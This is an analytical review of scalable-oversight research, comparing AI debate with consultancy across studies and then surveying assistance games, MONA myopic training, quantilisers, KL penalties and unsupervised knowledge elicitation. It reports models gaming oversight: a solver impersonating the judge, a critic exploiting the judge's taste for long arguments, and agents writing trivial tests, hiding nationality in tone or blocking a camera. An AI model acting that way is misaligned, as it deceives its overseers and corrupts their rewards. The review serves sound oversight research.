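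GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B, on tasks from ARC-AGI and a repaired version of BigCodeBench. Some debates used a model's only speech, and others used the best of four candidate speeches. Two datasets, two pairs of models, two formats and two ways of choosing speeches make 16 conditions. Debate lost to consultancy in 11, tied in 4 and won in 1.

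The largest loss came on programming problems where both GPT-5-mini proposers were wrong. The judge gave the correct verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge concluding that one of the models must be right after watching two confident models answer each other's objections. On those problems, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge would have given without any arguments, while debate changed 21%, and 76% of debate's changes were for the worse.

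Debate beat consultancy only on ARC-AGI, with GPT-5-mini, one proposer and the best of four speeches, where the judge scored 80.1% with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. With a single speech, debate had trailed by 72.6% to 78.0%, so choosing among speeches raised debate by 7.5 points and lowered consultancy by 3.0, a relative gain of 10.5. The Qwen pair showed a relative gain of 8.8 points in the same setting, but debate still didn't overtake consultancy. The researchers took this as a hint that training debaters might help, but called the idea speculative. On the programming tasks, two comparisons went slightly but significantly the other way.

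### How macro-F1 scores a judge

For their next study, Elasky and colleagues changed the metric from accuracy to macro-F1, the average of one score for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For right solutions, TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. For wrong solutions, TP is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP is the number of right solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of wrong solutions it accepts.

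The table compares three hypothetical judges on 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions a judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects.

| Invented judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% | 0.41 |
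| Tosses a coin | 35 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Checks the work | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 0.67 |

Plain accuracy can give the same score to a judge who accepts every solution and a judge who checks the work. Macro-F1 separates them, which matters because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. But macro-F1 can also rank a judge who tosses a coin above the one who accepts everything, although neither looks at the solutions. Balanced accuracy gives both of these judges 50%.

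### May 2026: debate wins with stronger models

The researchers dropped the format with two proposers from the new study because they realised that models judged only on their own answers have no incentive to engage with each other. They kept the format with one proposer and one critic, in which the critic reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and argues for its decision. The preprint covered code and logic, and Elasky and colleagues added mathematics in June.

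The table gives macro-F1 for debate, full consultancy, and opening-only consultancy, in which the judge sees the proposer's solution but no speeches defending it. The last column gives debate's gain in balanced accuracy over full consultancy.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Full consultancy | Opening-only consultancy | Balanced-accuracy gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
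| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
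| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

Debate clearly beat full consultancy in five of the eight rows. On code and logic, it gained mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals added almost nothing. With the stronger pairs, hiding every speech after the critic's opening one left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

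In their preprint, Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without help, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On code, neither condition held for gpt-oss or the weakest Qwen pair. The weakest Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the work in 67–82% of those from consultancy but only 16–31% of those from debate.

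The evidence for the checking condition is mixed. The stronger Qwen judge appeared to check the work almost every time, but it recognised the right verdict only 47% of the time when its critic was wrong, compared with 88% when the critic was right. The researchers write in their post that judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic. If so, the critic's lead over the judge explains most of the gain, and a team could measure that lead on a few hundred solved problems before re-running the full experiment. But these conditions come from five pairs of models, so they need testing on new pairs.

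### What changed between February and May

| | February study | May study, with the June update |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters / judges | GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash; Opus 4.6 / 4.5; Qwen3.5-122B / 35B; Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B; gpt-oss-120B / 20B |
| Datasets | Repaired BigCodeBench, ARC-AGI | CodeContests+, ARC-AGI-2, three sets of olympiad-level mathematics |
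| Protocol | One or two proposers; one speech or the best of four | One proposer and a critic that chooses whether to agree |
| Main metric | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |

The metric can't explain the reversal. Debate was also significantly ahead on plain accuracy, which a commenter had asked for, by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the same five rows. Using macro-F1 in February would probably not have made the result on code a success for debate either, since macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts 90% of wrong solutions.

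Dropping the two-proposer format explains part of the change. In February, debate did significantly worse than consultancy in six of the eight conditions with that format. If the researchers used the same standard for their overall count, debate also did poorly in the single-proposer format that they kept, losing five of the eight conditions, tying two and winning one.

The best evidence about capability comes from comparing models within the May study, which kept the format, questions and metric the same. On code, debate gained 14 points with the stronger Qwen pair but showed no clear gain with the other two pairs. However, general ability is a poor predictor of which pairs benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a lot from debate as a judge, while the judge gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. A capability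 trigger for debate should therefore measure how well the critic and the judge recognise errors rather than how many problems they can solve.

Qwen3-4B is the only direct link between the studies because it judged in both. In February, debate did not beat consultancy in any of its eight conditions. The May study used a much stronger debater, a revised protocol and new questions, but debate still gave Qwen3-4B no clear gain on code or mathematics. So the changes to the experiment were not enough to make debate work with this judge. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol, because the debater changed too, and it doesn't show whether a stronger judge would have succeeded under the February protocol.

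### The empty cell

To separate the effect of better models from the effect of a better experiment, a team needs results for old and new models under both the old and new protocols. The debate studies fill in the grid like this:

| | February protocol | May protocol |
|---|---|---|
| February models | Debate lost in 11 of 16 conditions | Partly filled: Qwen3-4B judged again, with a new debater, and gained nothing clear |
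| Stronger May models | **Empty: nobody ran this** | Debate won with the strong pairs |

The empty cell matters because different results there would support different conclusions. Suppose debate's gain is −5 points with old models and the old protocol, 0 with old models and the new protocol, and +14 with new models and the new protocol. These are three invented possibilities for the missing result:

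| Gain with new models, old protocol | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +14 | The new models were enough, and the new protocol adds nothing for them |
| +9 | Better models add 14 points under either protocol, and the new protocol adds 5 for either set of models |
| −5 | Better models help only under the new protocol |

In the last case, a strict re-run of the old experiment would have confirmed the old verdict, and the team would have abandoned a method that now works. Changing only the model shows how the new model affects results under the old protocol, but not whether that protocol was limiting the method.

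A standard calculation shows how much the two changes depend on each other. If G is the gain, with the models named first and the protocol second, the interaction is

G(new, new) − G(new, old) − G(old, new) + G(old, old).

In the three cases above, the interaction is −5, 0 and +14. Zero means the two effects simply add together. Estimating the interaction takes a lot of data because it combines the errors of four measurements. If each gain has an independent margin of error of ±3 points, the interaction has a margin of ±6, and reducing that to ±3 takes four times as many questions.

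The team could fill the empty cell by running the stronger models in the February formats. It should use the new questions, which leave more room for scores to improve. Ideally, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano would also debate the new questions under both protocols, so that all four results come from the same tasks. The team can compare metrics without extra runs if it has kept the raw outputs.

### Objections to the May result

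A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected to macro-F1, worrying that it might favour debate because consultancy makes judges accept more solutions.

The researchers recalculated their results with Youden's J and also worked out how much guessing could explain. On code, the stronger Qwen judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Accepting solutions at random at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates explains about 1 point of a 14-point gap. The balanced-accuracy figures in the results table also come from their reply.

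The metric does affect how large the gain looks. For the stronger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate's lead is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. Reporting only macro-F1 would make the lead look about six times as large as reporting only plain accuracy. The researchers' example of a Claude judge that always agreed with its consultant, with a macro-F1 of 0.378, illustrates the metric but doesn't accurately describe the judge, because their results table gives that pair 0.615 for consultancy.

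The same reader called for tests with a real adversary. He thought a critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer looked like "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that their debate is collaborative. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with consultancy fair, and said they wanted to train models in both collaborative and adversarial versions.

The May study supports using an independent critic to label solutions more accurately. Given this objection, though, it would not count as a re-run of adversarial debate for someone who had shelved that method in 2024, because it didn't test Irving, Christiano and Amodei's claim that honesty wins when two debaters compete.

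Another commenter noted that the critic and judge always came from the same model family. A judge may follow a related model's arguments more easily, but the two may also share blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and promised to test mixed pairs.

### Choosing the baseline for a re-run

Debate's success in the May study also depends on which form of consultancy it is compared with. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 against 0.682 for full consultancy, and the researchers count this as a win. But opening-only consultancy scored 0.750. The consultant's speeches had made the judge worse, and adding a critic brought the score roughly back to the opening-only level. On code, the same pair scored 0.791 with debate and 0.789 with the solution alone. For the weakest Qwen pair on mathematics, the solution alone beat full debate by 5 points.

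The stronger pairs do better in this comparison. Debate beats opening-only consultancy by 15 to 19 points for Gemini, Claude and the stronger Qwen pair on code, but by only 5 for that Qwen pair on mathematics. Debate's improved result therefore holds for the strongest pairs under this harder test, but in at most four rows rather than five.

Assigning the consultant's side can change the gain even more. Suppose a judge believes whatever a consultant argues 90% of the time. If the researchers assign the wrong answer in half of the cases, the judge's accuracy is

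0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

A debate protocol that reaches 72% would gain 22 points over the first baseline (50%) and 2 over the second (70%). A team that switched baselines while also updating its models could easily attribute the 20-point difference to the new models.

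Assigned sides are still useful for showing what happens when the consultant is trying to mislead. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A re-run should include the original baseline, so that its result can be compared with the old one. It should also include the strongest simple alternative available now, to show whether the method is worth using. For debate, that alternative is often to give the judge the solution without any speeches.

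### How other debate studies fit

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported an adversarial test in which a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides. The debaters defended assigned answers to questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

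The direct evidence that debate beats consultancy for these judges is weaker than those figures suggest. The percentages are consistent with samples of 92 and 80 people, which would give debate's 9-point lead a 95% interval of about −6 to +24 points. A larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), also found an advantage for debate. It ran 448 sessions of each kind on claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o arguing. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In both studies the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, so a fairer baseline would probably shrink debate's advantage.

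Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In the October study, when judges were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues reported better results in 2025: 69.8% for ordinary AI judges and 78.5% for judges told to imitate particular kinds of people. The two studies used different debaters, judges, topics and instructions, and Rahman's debaters had reference documents to cite, so the comparison doesn't show that AI judges got worse.

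The October results partly address the gap left by the May study's collaborative format. They suggest that strong modern debaters are not enough to make adversarial debate reliable for AI judges. But they cover only factual questions, so they don't fill the empty cell, which requires tests on code or logic puzzles.

#### A rival that also needs a better baseline

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a replacement for debate. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them, and each may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the exchange and decides. On 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models was right, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this protocol and 49.2% with debate.

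Debate also lost to double consultancy, a simpler baseline in which the judge reads independent arguments from both models. Double consultancy averaged 57.0% and beat debate in 8 of 12 conditions. Neither result conflicts with the May study, because the judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, were weak. When the researchers tried stronger judges, debate beat the new protocol by about 3 to 4 points.

The new protocol has its own baseline problem. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their answer almost every time, so it contributed very little. In every dataset, one model of each pair was right more often than the other. Always believing Claude Sonnet 4 in one pair and Kimi K2 Thinking in the other would have scored 64.6% on average, compared with 62.1% for the full protocol. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, whereas debate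 was originally meant to protect a judge from models that might not be.

#### Two attempts to train debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover–estimator debate, a newer design meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a complicated argument. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges to be most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator's penalty for each claim is (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

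The training failed with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's errors fluctuated without clear improvement, and the 1-billion-parameter prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the source text.

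Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that a model may be unable to learn in practice from rewards that favour honesty in theory. They say insufficient scale is not the main cause, but model scale is the first limitation they list, and their sample debate looks like the work of models too weak for the task. They also mention very short debates and unreliable checks of the simplest claims. They have results from only one cell of the two-by-two design. The experiment can't separate a bad protocol from weak models, so a decision record should give the reason for stopping as unresolved.

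Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had more success with a larger model and a simpler form of debate. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic's reward was the remaining share, so it gained by making the judge reject the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. The May study lacked this adversarial setup.

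Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy on new problems later fell even as the reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, since developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

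This result also depended on a detail of the protocol. Until the researchers limited how much the critic could write, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by another team, with a Qwen3-30B model, raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suggest that the other team restricted its model's reasoning because the questions were too easy for it. The two experiments used different models, questions and training methods, so this is another pair of opposing results that capability alone can't explain.

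Even the value of rebuttals depends on the setting. They made no difference to single verdicts in the May study, but in training with a deliberately weakened judge, a rebuttal from the solver kept the judge accurate for longer. A team that removed rebuttals because of the May result would have lost a part of the method that may help in training.

### False revivals

Even when only the model changes, some re-runs will show an improvement by chance. This becomes a serious problem when a team re-tests many ideas and only a few of them actually work better on the new model.

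Suppose a team re-runs 40 shelved ideas, and better models have made 4 of them work. Each test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change 80% of the time. It also has a 5% error rate, the chance that an idea that still doesn't work appears to succeed. The team can expect

4 × 0.8 = 3.2 real revivals and 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false ones.

So 1.8 of the 5 apparent revivals, or 36%, are false. That share is higher than the 5% error rate because there are nine times as many chances for a false success as for a real one.

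A confirmation run removes most of the false revivals. The team repeats only the 5 apparent successes, on new tasks, with the same power and error rate:

| | Real revivals | False revivals | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% |
| After a confirmation run | 2.56 | 0.09 | 3.4% |

This takes 45 runs instead of 40. Its main drawback is that it rejects another 0.64 real revivals on average, leaving the team with about 2.6 of the original 4. Using more questions in the confirmation run reduces this loss. With 95% power, the team would keep about 3.0 real revivals, and the false share would still be about 3%.

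In general, if a fraction r of the ideas has really changed, the power is s and the error rate is a, the false share after one run is

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + sr).

A single success is weaker evidence of a real change when real changes are rarer. If only 2 of the 40 ideas had changed, more than half of the apparent revivals would be false.

Trying several versions of a test makes this worse. Suppose the team tries five prompts for each idea and keeps the best result. If the five results are independent, the chance of at least one false success rises from 5% to 23%. The team would then expect about 8 false revivals, compared with at most 4 real ones. Results from different prompts are usually related, so the true figure would be lower, but the team should still fix the prompt before the confirmation run.

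The confirmation run needs new tasks because a method may succeed on the first set for reasons specific to those questions. Rerunning the same questions would repeat that success and invalidate the calculation above, which assumes that the two errors are independent. A bug in the scoring code or a weak baseline would also break that assumption, and new questions won't fix either problem. Having someone else write the scoring code, or at least adding another baseline, gives some protection against those errors.

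The mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June partly confirm their May study. The stronger Qwen pair gained 14.3 points of balanced accuracy on code, but only 6.3 points on mathematics. A smaller gain on the second attempt is common, because researchers tend to follow up results that looked unusually good the first time. For decisions about using debate, 6 points is probably the safer figure.

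## What later tests of other shelved methods found

Debate is unusual because largely the same researchers tested it twice within a few months. Researchers who return to other shelved methods usually change the method, the setting or both, so their results rarely show what effect a better model alone would have had. Three of the cases here come from the forum's list of abandoned ideas: assistance games, quantilisers and impact measures. The other two are short-horizon training and attempts to find out what a model knows without using labels.

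### Assistance games

In an assistance game, an AI assistant has to infer a goal that only the person it is helping knows. Both receive the same reward at each step, R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the current state, h is the human's action, a is the assistant's action, and θ is the hidden goal.

This uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose two goals are equally likely, the right action earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1. Guessing earns 0 on average, while asking first earns 9. Asking stays the better choice until the assistant is 95% sure of the goal. The assistant also gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the real goal rather than a rating.

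Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that the field largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally intractable and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments mostly used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

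Their own test was a building game based on Minecraft, in which the assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change. The researchers first trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

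AssistanceZero splits the problem in two. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the results were:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
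| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then benefit from stopping the person from building.

They also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned to imitate an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0.

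The success came from the new algorithm, since PPO failed in the same game. Better language models didn't contribute, and AlphaZero dates from 2017, so someone might have got a similar result years earlier. The result is stronger evidence that assistance games can produce a useful helper than that they solve an alignment problem. The experiment didn't measure deception, and the imitator corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF training. The game also scored every block correctly, so it doesn't test the objection that assistance games fail when designers misspecify the problem.

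Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for chatbots but don't test it. One language model would play a user with a task in mind and talk to the assistant, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had succeeded. Better models should help because they can probably imitate users more accurately. But the plan makes the reward depend on an AI judge, and in the debate-training experiment a solver with no critic learned to fool such a judge.

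### Short-horizon training

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the other terms are expected later rewards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. Myopic training sets γ to zero. The agent then gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off later.

Early proposals for myopic agents, which ignore the future, stayed mostly conceptual. Such agents seem poorly suited to any long task, and in 2020 Ngo questioned the value of myopic training because a model might learn to plan anyway.

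*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) kept the short horizon but added an overseer who looks ahead. The agent maximises r₀ + A, where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer sets A without seeing what the action leads to.

Its purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with these invented rewards:

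| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Later reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, but for a myopic agent both rows are worth 0.9, so a little approval for thoroughness is enough to make it choose the thorough tests.

The researchers ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash on simple Python problems. In the test-writing step, the model earned a reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were easy to pass and code that failed a separate, high-quality set of tests. After MONA training, it earned less reward but wrote better code. These results held across ten runs of each training method.

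In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality in every case but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70%. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent didn't learn this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information.

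To test longer sequences, the original MONA team used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the training results the team released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none, while 99.9% of the MONA agent's behaviour was as the designers intended. Heath did not repeat the training, so these figures confirm what the team published but are not an independent replication.

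The MONA agent in that comparison received perfect approval, calculated from a policy known to be safe. Heath replaced this with approval from a trained classifier. In his best run he saw no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had probably not learned enough to do the task or to hack. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether a competent agent would hack.

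How well MONA works depends heavily on how the overseer decides on approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected answer for each test, and it may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand.

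In the main language-model comparisons, both agents received the same rewards, so the shorter horizon made the difference, not a better model. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at the coding task for training to show much effect. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on then-current systems because the risks were still limited and monitoring was a simpler remedy, though that advice could also go out of date.

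A participant in the forum discussion of abandoned ideas argued that developers already train myopically by accident, because they often end each training episode after a single reply. He wasn't sure this was still true, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a trend towards longer horizons.

### Quantilisers and the KL penalty

A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take, and chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If one in a million actions from that distribution causes a disaster, at most one in 100,000 does with a quantiliser at q = 10%.

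The guarantee gets weaker as the quantiliser optimises harder. With q = 0.1%, the limit in this example rises to one disaster in 1,000 actions. This trade-off and the difficulty of finding a trusted source worth imitating probably help explain why interest faded.

The same forum participant called the KL penalty a more elegant version of quantilisation. This penalty for drifting from a reference model subtracts β × KL from the reward, where β sets its strength. The best possible policy under this rule gives each output y a probability proportional to

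π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the output's probability under the reference model and r(y) is its reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that can test the claim. A model has three possible outputs with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The last is a rare "hack" that a faulty reward scores at 0.64, slightly above the best output's 0.62. The middle output scores 0.48. Different ways of choosing an output give these results:

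| Rule | Best output | Middle output | Hack | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Always take the highest score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |

The claim looks right so far, since both rules improve on the trusted distribution and avoid the collapse that comes from always taking the highest score. But if the fault in the reward is worse and the hack scores 1.64, the hack's share under the KL penalty rises from 4% to 99.9%. The quantiliser still chooses the hack 20% of the time, because it uses only the ranking.

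A quantiliser sets a fixed limit on how much more likely each output can become. The KL penalty depends on the average change, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any change. If rewards stay within a range of width 1, the penalty implies a limit, but with β = 0.1 that limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times the original probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularisation doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, in which a few outputs receive hugely inflated rewards.

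The KL objective and quantilisers also have different origins. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which researchers adapted for language models in 2019. Calling this a revival of quantilisers would be misleading, since nobody went back to them and tested them.

#### Repeated training stages

The participant also raised an objection to his own claim. If changes at each training stage are measured against the model from the previous stage, the model can move far from the original in small steps. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a set-up in which the result of each round becomes the reference for the next.

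The formula shows what happens when the reward stays the same. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β), so m rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/m. In the original example, with the hack scored at 0.64, the probabilities develop like this:

| Rounds | Equivalent β in one round | Share of hack | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
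| 5 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Quality rises at first, so a team that checked only the early rounds would see no reason to stop. The objection is correct, but it also applies to quantilisers. Taking the top 10% of the top 10% leaves the top 1%, which in this example consists entirely of the hack. A fixed reference protects the model in both cases. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, so even a single stage may start some way from the pretrained model.

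#### A closer relative

Best-of-N sampling is closer to a quantiliser than the KL penalty is. The system draws N candidate outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only choose an output it has drawn, so no output becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. A soft version chooses among the candidates at random, favouring high scores, and has the same limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another variant, which draws a random number of candidates and comes provably close to the KL-penalised optimum.

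*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the soft version on models that control robots, with 75 candidates in each of 60 cases. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by about 8–9 percentage points, but the softest lost most of that gain because the scores had little effect on its choices. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the protection modest. The results support the general idea of limited optimisation, but they do not test quantilisers themselves.

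### Finding a model's knowledge without labels

If a model knows more than its supervisors, they can't give it reliable labels to learn from. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to find what the model itself treats as true. It takes a statement and its negation, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", and reads the model's activations for each. A small probe turns these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. As *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) sets out, training minimises

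(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Neither term requires a label for which statement is true. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. If the probe gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 1.45.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that many features other than knowledge satisfy these conditions. For example, if each prompt mentions Alice's opinion of a statement, a probe that gives 1 to whatever Alice believes and 0 to its negation has a loss of zero, even if Alice is always wrong. In their experiments, unsupervised methods often found the most prominent feature of the activations rather than knowledge. They expected future unsupervised methods to have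 the same problem.

This criticism is about the idea behind the method, so a better model wouldn't necessarily help. In practice, CCS training also doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found.

#### A successor and a partial re-run

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a different method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels D that maximises

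U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between the two. Predictability favours labels that follow one concept the model understands. The contradiction count stops the search from giving every example the same label. ICM starts with a few random labels, adds or revises others one at a time, and occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

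They also ran CCS with its original settings on Llama 3 models. This makes it a partial re-run, because the method was unchanged but the questions were different:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognise common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
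| Choose the better chat reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

CCS still performed poorly on newer models, even though the researchers reported its best result across the model's layers. It barely beat guessing on chat replies. The comparison favours ICM in one way, though, because ICM trains the whole model while CCS trains only a small probe.

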